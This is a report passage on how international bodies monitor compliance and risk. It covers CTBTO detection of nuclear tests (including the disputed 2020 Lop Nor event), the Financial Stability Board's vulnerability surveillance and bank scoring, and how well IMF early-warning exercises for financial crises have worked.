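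Magnitude = 4.13 + 0.9 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An error of 0.3 in the magnitude therefore changes the yield by a factor of about two. The constants also depend on the rock and the depth of the bomb, and no outsider has measured either at the North Korean site. The same problem caused a political row in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of testing above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019) recounts that the old, cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better than the hot rock under Nevada, so Soviet bombs seemed bigger than they were. Scientists from both countries had to take measurements at each other's test sites to confirm this and calibrate the distant sensors.

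The radioactive evidence from North Korea's tests is patchy. In 2006, when only ten of the planned forty noble-gas stations were running, xenon-133 was detected at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km from the test site. In 2013, two xenon isotopes reached Takasaki and a station in eastern Russia in proportions that fitted a nuclear explosion. Tracing the air back gave two possible source regions, one around the test site and the other on the border between China and Mongolia. De Meutter and colleagues found that xenon detected at Takasaki after the January 2016 test was consistent with a leak from the test site and hard to explain by any single distant civilian source, though they could not exclude a local one. After the 2017 test, the CTBTO's stations found no radioactive trace, but South Korea's own detectors picked up xenon-133 on 13 occasions, The Japan Times (2017) reported. Extra detectors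 near the site can evidently fill some of the network's gaps.

The 2009 test left no radioactive trace. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* cites an estimate that North Korea had contained more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material, and allows that the event might have been a conventional explosion made to look nuclear. That would have taken about 5,000 tonnes of explosives, or 200 lorryloads of 25 tonnes each, which is possible but would be odd for a country that had already tested a bomb. Faking the 2017 test would, by the same calculation, have taken about 10,000 lorryloads, so the size of that blast alone is strong evidence that it was nuclear.

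### Small explosions and missing inspections

The network can identify a nuclear explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, but the treaty bans explosions of any size. Its defenders argue that a country developing its first bomb would learn little from tests below that size. Countries with long testing experience could learn more, and they now accuse each other of conducting such tests.

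A state can also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The air in the cavity absorbs part of the shock before it reaches the rock. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) describes a Soviet test that seismologists abroad missed for this reason, and estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a 1-kiloton blast. The state would have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres of rock unnoticed, and gas might still escape through cracks. Thick salt is the best material because it seals. An ordinary tunnel is easier to make and still weakens the signal by a factor of five to ten.

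If a signal is doubtful, the treaty allows an on-site inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, provided at least 30 of the 51 members of a future executive council approve it. No inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required states are not among them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. For now, inspectors can only practise. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, says in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, searching a site where colleagues had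 planted evidence of an imaginary test.

Even with complete evidence, the CTBTO would not declare that a state had broken the treaty. It supplies data and analysis. Any signatory can check the data, and governments decide for themselves whether an explosion was nuclear. This protects the staff from accusations of taking sides, but it also leaves no neutral body responsible for settling disputes.

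### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the exact time of the alleged test and a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time, in the region of China's Lop Nor test site. The events were far too weak to establish their cause from this data alone.

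The two statements are compatible, since the first denied only a recognisable nuclear test, not every tremor. If the formula for North Korea held at Lop Nor, which nobody has shown, magnitude 2.75 would correspond to an explosion of about 30 tonnes in solid rock. If the explosion was muffled tenfold, it could have been around 300 tonnes, roughly the size the United States alleges. The event could equally have been a mining blast or a small earthquake.

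Kitov searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of known past events. It found 30 small events in the region, where the ordinary bulletin is complete only above about magnitude 4. Twelve of them were on 22 June. Most were in places with a history of earthquakes or industry, and 20 of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining. These results make small tremors in the area look unremarkable, but the method works best near places where something similar has happened before, so it could miss a first explosion at a new spot. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite pictures that would support or disprove the accusation.

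China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the matter. By 2026 the xenon had decayed, and inspectors would probably have had to drill for debris. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives and released tracer gases in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Better methods may lower the threshold, but each one-unit drop in magnitude means roughly ten times as many earthquakes to rule out.

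### Which activities can be sensed from afar

Remote sensing works when an activity unavoidably leaves a trace that is distinctive and strong enough to detect from a distance. Identifying a large underground nuclear test takes more than one kind of sensor. The test will shake the ground, but ordinary explosives could do the same. Xenon would show that the explosion was nuclear, but it may stay underground. Whether a state can hide a trace also depends on the cost, such as that of the excavation needed for decoupling.

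Other steps towards a bomb are harder to detect. Separating plutonium from used fuel releases krypton-85, which travels as well as xenon. But krypton-85 has a half-life of almost 11 years, so the gas from a small secret plant mixes with what large civilian plants have released over decades. Uranium centrifuges release very little that a distant sensor could detect.

A large data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat that can be detected from outside, though neither shows what its computers are calculating. An outbreak of disease may leave no trace that another country can detect until an infected traveller arrives. A bank's debts have no physical trace, so financial monitors have to work from records that banks and governments supply.

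## How does the Financial Stability Board look for weak points?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no treaty or inspectors, and its secretariat has about 40 people. It pools what central banks, finance ministries and regulators know about their own markets, and looks for weaknesses that could spread from one country to another. This works best where members already collect good data, as they do on big banks, and less well for newer kinds of lending. The FSB gave no specific warning of the bank failures of March 2023.

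### An association without legal powers

The G20, a group of large economies, created the FSB at its London summit in April 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. The board replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which seven rich countries had set up in 1999 and which did not include China, India or Brazil.

The largest economies have three seats each, usually for the central bank, the finance ministry and the markets regulator. The IMF, the World Bank and the groups that write international financial standards are also members. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, hosts the secretariat in Basel. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB.

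The members decide by consensus in a body called the Plenary. Under the FSB's charter, they promise to apply international standards and to undergo reviews by other members. No court can enforce these promises, because the FSB's decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

However, the members have strong powers at home. A national bank supervisor can send examiners into a bank and demand to see its books. Through them, the FSB has access to a great deal of inspection work, but only the results its members are able and willing to share.

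### Looking for weaknesses instead of triggers

The same vulnerability can turn many different shocks into a crisis, so a monitor that finds it does not have to guess which shock will come first. American money market funds, for example, offer cash on demand but hold some debts that are hard to sell quickly. Investors rushed to withdraw their money from these funds in September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The pandemic caused another rush in March 2020, when regulators had known about the weakness for more than eleven years.

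The FSB (2021) based its surveillance framework on four principles. The first is to focus on vulnerabilities that could matter globally, which excludes most trouble at a single bank. The second is to scan the system methodically and look ahead, while staying flexible enough to examine unexpected problems. The third is to allow for differences among countries, since a level of household debt that is safe in one may be dangerous in another. The fourth is to avoid repeating work that others do better, such as the IMF's reviews of national economies.

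The framework also sorts vulnerabilities into those that are material now, those that may become material within two to three years, and those that are further off. This helps keep slow-developing problems on the agenda when something more urgent is in the news.

The Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities, made up of FSB members, debates how serious each weakness is. A technical group prepares the analysis, and the committee also runs an early warning exercise with the IMF on unlikely but very damaging scenarios. The committee focuses on net vulnerability, which is what remains after allowing for resilience. For instance, heavy borrowing by funds is less worrying if the banks that lend to them hold plenty of capital.

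If the committee finds a material weakness, it reports to the Plenary and alerts the bodies that write the rules, and the members study and monitor the problem more closely. The FSB publishes its overall view in annual reports and press releases, but outsiders seldom learn how the committee ranked a particular risk or which members disagreed, so it is hard to judge afterwards how accurate its assessments were.

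### Private credit, from data to recommendation

The FSB used this process to examine private credit, which it defines as lending by non-banks, mostly investment funds, directly to medium-sized companies on terms the two sides negotiate privately. It collected surveys and figures from authorities in eight jurisdictions, added commercial data and spoke to people in the market. It published the results in May 2026 as the *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit*.

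The FSB estimated that the private credit market was worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024. About $1 trillion of this was in the United States, where private credit had tripled since 2019. A typical borrower owed five to six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with about four times for companies with comparable loans from banks and other investors. Many borrowers make optimistic adjustments to their earnings, and without these the figure may be closer to seven times.

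There were also early signs of strain. About 12 per cent of loans let the borrower add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. In roughly half of these, the borrower can switch to this arrangement later, and a switch often means that it is short of money. One study of American lenders linked such switches to a rise of one to two percentage points in the borrower's chance of falling behind in the next quarter, from a normal 3 per cent.

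Direct lending by banks to private credit funds looked small. Members reported about $220 billion in credit lines, or less than 0.5 per cent of the banks' total assets, although commercial estimates ran from $270 billion to $500 billion. The indirect links are more worrying, because about half of the companies that borrow from private credit funds also have arrangements with banks, usually credit lines for emergencies. A recession could therefore hit banks through the funds and the companies at the same time.

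Banks also pay funds to take on the risk of bank loans, and sometimes the risk comes back to the banking system. Suppose a fund puts up $40 million to cover the first losses on one bank's loans, but has borrowed $30 million of this from a second bank. If the loans go bad and the fund has no other money, the second bank loses $30 million. Only $10 million of the risk has left the banking system, and both banks may be unaware of this.

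The FSB could not measure most of these links because the data were missing or its members could not share them. Private credit funds have no category of their own in the European Union's reporting rules, and each fund reports details of only its five largest holdings. British officials had to sort banks' loans by hand, and their total is probably too low. American authorities had a breakdown of bank lending by type of loan but could not legally share it with the FSB.

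Two American bankruptcies in late 2025 showed why such gaps matter. First Brands, a maker of car parts, and Tricolor, a car dealer and lender, had hidden much of their borrowing. Some of the links among their lenders became clear only after the two companies failed. The companies that failed around that time had creditors in eleven jurisdictions, but markets absorbed the losses without much trouble.

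The FSB proposed 23 core measures for authorities to track, such as the funds' debts, how often investors can withdraw and how many borrowers spend more cash than they earn. The FSB (2026) encouraged authorities to fill the gaps in their data, agree on definitions, study the links with insurers and private equity firms, and share their supervision methods. It set no deadline, and members still have to work out how to calculate some of the measures.

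These requests are modest for a market that had grown so fast, and they came late. The estimate of the market's size was already 16 months old on publication, and by then investors had rushed to withdraw from several American funds. At one fund worth $33 billion, withdrawal requests reached 14 per cent of its value, though such funds often pay out no more than 5 per cent a quarter. Still, better figures are a sensible first step, because nobody can set a reasonable limit on bank lending to these funds while estimates of that lending differ by a factor of two. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FSB still highlighted private credit among the main risks, along with volatile government bonds and AI.

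### Scoring the banks that matter most

The FSB has far better data on large banks. Each November since 2011, it has published a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed the scoring method, which has 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories.

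| Category | What the indicators measure |
|---|---|
| Size | Loans, other assets and commitments to lend |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, underwriting and trading |
| Complexity | Derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and assets without a market price |
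| Cross-border activity | Claims on and debts to people and companies abroad |

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000:

Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

They combine the indicators within each category, cap the substitutability score at 500 points, and then average the five categories. A bank goes on the list if it scores 130 points or more, which means it accounts on average for at least 1.3 per cent of the activity measured.

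Suppose a bank has 2 per cent of the sample's total for size, 1.5 per cent for interconnectedness, 1 per cent for substitutability, 3 per cent for complexity and 2.5 per cent for cross-border activity. Its category scores are 200, 150, 100, 300 and 250, which average 200. This puts it in bucket 1, where it must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more). If its risk-weighted assets are $800 billion, the extra capital is $8 billion.

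If the bank expands its derivatives business and its share for complexity rises to 5 per cent, its overall score becomes 240, which moves it to bucket 2 and raises the extra capital to $12 billion. The bank then has to decide whether the new business is worth another $4 billion of its shareholders' money. The extra capital is meant to make the bank safer, and its cost is meant to discourage the bank from becoming more dangerous to others.

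The extra capital rises from 1 per cent to 3.5 per cent (FSB, 2025). The latest list, from 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the year before.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
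| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3 and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to bucket 1, mainly because of changes in complexity, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). The FSB (2025) gave the same main reason for the previous year's moves, which included Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China each moving up a bucket.

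Outsiders can check the arithmetic, because the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's figures. But because a score is a share of a total, it would not change if every bank in the sample doubled in size, even though the system might be far more dangerous. Banks can also lower their scores by cutting back some activities just before the end of the year, when supervisors collect the figures. The Basel Committee found signs of this and in 2024 proposed using averages over the year.

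### Checking what members have promised

FSB members must accept peer reviews, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. Officials from other members' authorities send a questionnaire, study the answers and write a draft, which a committee discusses before the FSB publishes it. Some reviews cover one country, and others compare all the members on one subject. The FSB also tracks progress on the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis and monitors six areas more closely, including bank capital, derivatives and bankers' pay.

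These checks have found many unkept promises. According to the FSB's *Implementation Monitoring*, an October 2025 peer review found gaps and inconsistencies in how countries apply the FSB's recommendations on crypto-assets, which lets companies choose the country with the weakest rules.

The same month, a group under Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB, reported interim findings on about 15 years of financial reform. The FSB (2025) acknowledged that members had not fully achieved "full, timely and consistent implementation" and that this left the financial system vulnerable to shocks. The group reviewed rules for banks, other lenders, derivatives and crypto-assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025). The admission is more credible because it came from insiders, who had reason to present their own work well. The review's final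 report followed in October 2026.

Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital and liquidity, shows how long delays can last. Supervisors agreed its final part in December 2017 and meant it to start in January 2022, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The United Kingdom later chose January 2027 for most of it. The United States had not adopted the final part when the interim findings came out, almost eight years after supervisors agreed it.

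### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its profits did not include the losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, but these losses came to about $15 billion, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

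American regulators knew about the general problem and had published an estimate that the country's banks had about $620 billion in unrealised losses on securities. The FSB had also warned in 2022 that rising interest rates could expose weaknesses, but it worried mostly about funds and other non-banks.

SVB could not have made the FSB's bank list, because its score would have been far below the cutoff of 130. Two days after regulators closed SVB, the American government guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank in New York because it feared that the run would spread. The FSB's method scores each bank separately, so it can miss a group of smaller banks that share a weakness, when the failure of one makes customers of the others nervous.

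Much of the blame belongs to national supervisors, and an international monitor that relies on them will usually share their mistakes. The Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against SVB, about three times as many as for similar banks, but did not force it to fix the problems quickly. In 2019 the United States had also exempted banks of SVB's size from the full international rule on holding liquid assets. The Federal Reserve later estimated that under the old rule SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The exemption broke no agreement, because the international rule formally covers only internationally active banks.

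Credit Suisse is a harder case for the FSB to explain, because the bank had been on its list since 2011. At the end of 2022 it was in bucket 1, and its main capital ratio was 14.1 per cent, well above the minimum. After years of scandals and losses, clients had withdrawn about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of that year. The run resumed in March, and on 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. The central bank provided large emergency loans, and the state guaranteed some of the losses.

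A bank's place on the FSB's list reflects how much damage its failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. A healthy bank and a failing one can have the same score, and a bank that is losing clients may move down the list as it shrinks. Listed banks must hold extra capital, which is supposed to make failure less likely. It did not help Credit Suisse much, because clients doubted the bank's future profits and its managers more than its current finances.

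Large banks on the list must also have a plan for an orderly failure, in which bondholders bear losses and the bank keeps running. Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse but did not use it because ministers feared it would set off an international crisis. In October 2023 the FSB concluded that the plan would have been a workable alternative, though it also found legal problems with imposing losses on bonds sold in the United States. Nobody can be sure who was right, but the case suggests that a government with one weekend to decide may find a plan too risky even if supervisors approved it in calmer times.

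During the crisis, the Swiss authorities also had to create a public guarantee for the central bank's emergency loans by decree. The FSB had published principles for this kind of funding in 2016, but most of the jurisdictions in its October 2026 peer review still lacked adequate plans.

Peer review also came too late for Credit Suisse. The FSB reviewed Switzerland in 2012 and not again until after the bank had collapsed. In February 2024 the reviewers recommended more staff and stronger powers for the Swiss supervisor. These suggestions were useful, but reviews about a decade apart cannot track a bank whose clients can withdraw their money within days.

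### Can the FSB get results without giving orders?

Critics argue that the FSB is too weak because it cannot compel anyone to act. It also cannot compel members to hand over data, which weakens it at an earlier stage. Because it needs consensus, the authorities responsible for a market have a say in what the FSB publishes about it. This may partly explain the careful wording of the private credit report.

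Defenders reply that these standards need no foreign enforcer, because central banks and ministries act on what they helped to write, and the officials who agree a standard in Basel often apply it themselves at home. The extra capital requirement for big banks is good evidence for this. The countries where these banks are based all adopted it, and the United States added a second calculation that usually requires more capital. In China, the extra requirement for Industrial and Commercial Bank of China rose from 1.5 to 2 per cent when the bank moved up a bucket in 2025. A binding treaty might have taken many years to negotiate and set a lower requirement.

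This argument is strongest when the memory of a crisis is fresh, the members largely agree and anyone can see who has complied. It weakens as the officials who wrote a standard retire and their successors come under pressure from banks at home. Members also watch each other. The European Union postponed its new capital rules for banks' trading business until January 2027, largely because the United States had not adopted its own version and European banks would have been at a disadvantage.

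## Do early warnings of financial crises work?

Early warnings can show where a financial crisis has become more likely, but not when it will start, and most alarms are false. The IMF gave governments almost no warning of the 2008 crisis, although it had much of the evidence. Since 2009 the IMF and the FSB have briefed ministers in private twice a year on unlikely but very damaging risks. It is hard to judge how well these briefings work, partly because when a government acts on a warning and no crisis follows, the action may have prevented the crisis or the warning may have been false.

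### What the IMF said before 2008

The IMF publishes regular reports on the world economy and its financial markets, and its staff visit and assess individual member countries. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined what the IMF had told governments through this work between 2004 and mid-2007. The office expected the IMF to have pointed out the weaknesses behind the financial crisis that followed, but not to have predicted when it would happen. The office's report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), found that the IMF had mostly failed to point out these weaknesses.

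In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, the IMF noted that unusual types of mortgage were spreading in the United States. It expected a housing slowdown to do little harm to the financial sector, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and banks had sold many of the loans to investors. By mid-2007 some American mortgage lenders had failed, but IMF staff still described the main banks as sound. They also encouraged Germany and Canada to catch up with American financial innovation and to loosen rules, some of which later helped protect those countries.

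Iceland's banks grew from about the size of its economy in 2003 to almost ten times that. In 2007 IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". A member of the IMF's Board objected that Iceland was operating like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets, but this did not change the assessment. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008.

The IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned in a speech in August 2005 that financial innovation could make the system more fragile and that a loss of confidence might freeze lending between banks. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not follow up on it. Its reports on financial stability mentioned many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and under reassuring headlines. The danger the IMF stressed most was a sudden fall in the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for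 safety.

The IMF had figures on credit growth and household debt but ignored or misread many of them, which was a bigger problem than missing data. In April 2008 it estimated from existing data that financial firms might lose about $1 trillion. Senior officials in some rich countries called the figure alarmist.

### Why the evidence did not lead to a warning

Most IMF staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. Lamdany and colleagues call this groupthink. The economic models that staff valued most included financial markets only in rudimentary form. Staff were also reluctant to contradict central banks such as the US Federal Reserve, which had more data and many respected economists.

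The IMF's departments shared too little of what they knew. In one survey, almost half of respondents in the departments that assess countries said they seldom or never used the IMF's own report on global financial stability. Comments from other departments usually arrived when a draft was nearly finished, and authors made few changes.

Staff also found it hard to criticise the large members that hold most of the votes. "You're owned by these governments," one told the evaluators. Staff reported no open pressure from the United States to change their conclusions, though it refused repeated requests for a full assessment of its financial system. Officials in some other large countries pressed staff to soften reports. Many staff censored themselves because they expected their managers to side with the government in any dispute.

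The IMF did better with emerging economies, which it had watched closely since the crises of the 1990s. Its Vulnerability Exercise, which began in 2001, rates how exposed countries are to a crisis. Using data from September 2007, it gave a medium or high rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF loan. This is weaker evidence of success if it gave the same ratings to many countries that came through unharmed. The exercise left out rich countries, and some senior staff admitted that it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list.

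The IMF added the rich countries in 2009. Its staff then tested the new method on data from 2006, and the method rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risks. But the designers already knew which countries had got into trouble, so the test shows that the signs were in the data but doesn't show that anyone would have picked them out at the time. The evaluators also had hindsight when they singled out Rajan's speech from everything else people were worrying about in 2005. Their finding that the IMF treated members unevenly doesn't depend on hindsight, because IMF staff and Board members had proposed including the rich countries as early as 2003.

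### The Early Warning Exercise

In late 2008 the G20 asked the IMF and the FSB to set up a joint Early Warning Exercise. The two bodies held a trial run in spring 2009 and presented the first full exercise that October. The exercise covers tail risks, unlikely events with very large consequences. The IMF's ordinary reports describe the most likely course of the economy and the main risks to it, while the exercise is meant to go beyond these and trace how trouble in one market could spread to others.

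In the exercise's early years, a group of about eight IMF staff from four departments drew up the list of possible topics, according to *Coordination Critical to Ensuring the Early Warning Exercise Is Effective* (Brooks, Clarke and colleagues, 2013). The group consulted investors, central bankers and academics. The IMF's first deputy managing director, its second-in-command, helps make the final choice of topics and gives the presentation. The FSB draws its topics from its regular surveillance and what its members report.

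IMF (2010) stresses that staff use a range of models rather than relying on one. Some models estimate the chance of a crisis, others measure whether houses are overpriced, and others trace bank lending between countries to show where losses would fall. Staff then apply their own judgement, since the next crisis may not resemble any in the data, and they do not try to predict when it will happen.

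The IMF and the FSB present their warnings to a committee of finance ministers and central bank governors that meets twice a year. Robinson (2014) describes the sessions in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*. Attendance was limited to two people per committee seat, but that still put about 80 people in the room. Only a few designated speakers received papers in advance, and nobody took formal minutes. The IMF and the FSB had 15 minutes each. The IMF rated countries green, amber or red, which could embarrass a minister whose country was red.

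The IMF says it keeps the content confidential so that people can speak frankly and nobody mistakes an unlikely scenario for its main forecast. A public warning could also set off a panic. If investors learned that the IMF thought a country might run out of foreign currency, they could sell its bonds and bring on the shortage. Robinson accepts that some findings could unsettle markets, but points out that people outside the IMF were already discussing many of the topics, and recommends publishing more.

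Robinson found that ministers were keen to attend but often told their staff little about what they had heard. Very few officials could name a policy the exercise had influenced. In one of the rare examples, a central bank governor asked staff to look into a risk to their country. The IMF did not systematically follow up on its warnings.

The two organisations also worked together less than they were supposed to. An IMF staff member, asked how much coordination there was, told Brooks and colleagues that "zero would not be a bad approximation". *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* (Momani, Brooks and colleagues, 2013), a longer paper by the same five researchers, argued that the exercise was therefore losing much of the benefit of being joint. The IMF knows more about economies and government debt, and the FSB about regulation, so they could miss a danger that involves both. In 2012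 the two organisations stopped agreeing on a common list of risks, partly because it took so much work.

Events in 2013 show both the value and the limits of the IMF's Early Warning Exercise. The Federal Reserve had been buying bonds to hold down interest rates, and some IMF staff feared that stopping would cause turmoil in emerging economies. In April the IMF predicted in its main economic report that any effect would be limited and temporary. In the private exercise, however, it advised governments to prepare for volatility and suggested what to do. On 22 May the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, unsettled markets with testimony to Congress, and interest rates in emerging economies rose much more than standard models had predicted. The warning was right, but it came only about a month ahead and few people heard it.

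The evaluators were more positive a few years later. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019) found that the exercise had become a respected source of insight, but noted that no major crisis had yet tested the reforms. The IMF's culture may have changed less than its methods. In a 2013 staff survey, fewer than one in five economists below management level felt able to challenge the usual way of doing things. In a later survey, almost one in five staff complained that superiors had unduly influenced their work, according to Devex's *Staffers complain of undue influence as IMF pledges safeguards*.

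### How a warning model works

The simplest statistical models compare an economic figure with a threshold. The IMF's exercise for emerging economies used 28 such indicators when Robinson described it. One was the current account deficit, which is roughly how much more a country pays the rest of the world than it earns from abroad. This indicator scored 1 if the deficit was above 2.5 per cent of national income and 0 otherwise. The model then added up the scores, giving more weight to indicators with a better record. An indicator that had missed 20 per cent of past crises and given false alarms in 20 per cent of calm cases would get a weight of 100 − 20 − 20 = 60. With rates of 30 and 40 per cent, it would get 30.

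The logit model, which *A systematic review of early warning systems in finance* (2023) also describes, combines several indicators into a probability:

Probability of a crisis = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an indicator, such as inflation, and a computer chooses a and the b's to fit past crises as closely as possible. Suppose a model's only indicator is credit growth, in per cent a year, and z = −4 + 0.15 × credit growth. If credit grows by 5 per cent, the probability of a crisis is about 4 per cent. If it grows by 15 per cent, the probability is about 15 per cent.

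Someone still has to decide how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. A low threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms. Because crises are rare, even a fairly accurate model will give mostly false alarms. Suppose crises begin in 4 per cent of country-years (one country observed for one year), and a model catches 80 per cent of them but also raises an alarm in 20 per cent of calm years. In 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

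| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 192 | 224 |
| No alarm | 8 | 768 | 776 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 224 alarms come before a crisis. The alarms are still informative, because the chance of a crisis is about 14 per cent after an alarm and only 1 per cent without one. But an average country would get an alarm roughly every four and a half years and a crisis every 25, so a finance minister could easily conclude from experience that the model was useless.

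With a stricter threshold, the model might catch only half of the crises but raise false alarms in just 5 per cent of calm years. Of its 68 alarms, 20 (29 per cent) would be correct, but it would miss 20 crises instead of 8. The IMF chose the thresholds for its emerging-economy indicators to minimise the percentage of crises missed plus the percentage of calm years with false alarms. By that rule the looser threshold is better, with a total of 40 against 55. Since calm years are 24 times as common as crises in this example, the rule in effect treats one missed crisis as being as bad as 24 false alarms. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about how much harm each error does, which statistics cannot settle.

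An alarm that is right one time in seven can justify a cheap precaution but rarely a drastic one. Suppose a crisis costs a country 10 per cent of a year's income, and making banks hold more capital costs 0.5 per cent and would halve the damage. After an alarm, the extra capital would save 0.7 per cent on average, which is more than it costs. In a year chosen at random, it would save only 0.2 per cent. A severe limit on lending that cost 2 per cent and prevented all the damage would save 1.4 per cent on average after an alarm, so the alarm alone would not justify it.

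### Predicting crises that are not in the data

A model can fit past crises well and still fail to predict new ones. If researchers test 100 useless indicators, and each has a 5 per cent chance of fitting the past by luck, about five will seem to work. Crises are also rare, and their causes change. One study covered by the 2023 review linked banking crises between 1980 and 1994 to low growth, high inflation and high real interest rates. The United States had none of these to a marked degree in 2006.

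To test a model fairly, researchers fit it to one set of data and then try it on crises outside that set. In *Predicting Fiscal Crises*, Hellwig (2021) did this for crises in government finances. The standard statistical models that many policy institutions use did no better than a simple rule of thumb, but machine-learning methods, which search for more complicated patterns, were more accurate.

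Machine learning does not always outperform older methods. *Are Crises Predictable?* (2020) describes a 2019 study in which the ordinary logit model predicted banking crises fairly well, while the newer methods still needed work. More recently, machine learning did better than older methods at forecasting which countries would get new IMF loans, according to PRS Group's *Geopolitics and Machine Learning*. But a loan is not the same as a crisis, because a government has to request it and may delay for political reasons.

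The results seem to depend on the type of crisis and the data, so no method has a clear general advantage. The IMF has still added machine learning to its Vulnerability Exercise, which now covers all its members (IMF, *How to Assess Country Risk*, 2021). A complicated model makes a warning harder to defend. Many officials told Robinson that even the IMF's earlier, simpler models were a "black box", and a minister who does not understand why a country has a red mark is unlikely to take an unpopular decision because of it.

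### When a warning works

If a government acts on a warning and no crisis follows, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the policy worked or the alarm was false. In the example above, suppose governments responded to every alarm and so prevented half of the 32 crises that the model had caught. Only 16 of the 224 alarms, or 7 per cent, would then come before a crisis, half the original share. The share of crises missed would also appear to rise, from a fifth (8 of 40) to a third (8 of 24). If governments prevented all 32 crises, all 224 alarms would look false.

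A public warning can also cause the crisis it predicts. If investors pull their money out of a country because of a warning, the resulting crisis will appear to confirm it, even if the country would otherwise have been safe. So once people act on warnings, counting hits and misses can overstate or understate how accurate the warnings are.

Evaluators can partly solve this problem by checking whether the weakness was real and whether governments reduced it. If a warning was about companies' foreign debt, for example, they can check whether that debt fell and how the companies coped when the currency next fell. They can also compare countries that acted with countries that got the same warning and did nothing. But governments that act may be better run in other ways, so the comparison may make the warning look more effective than it was. Outsiders cannot do any of this while the warnings stay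 secret.

### Acting early is a political choice

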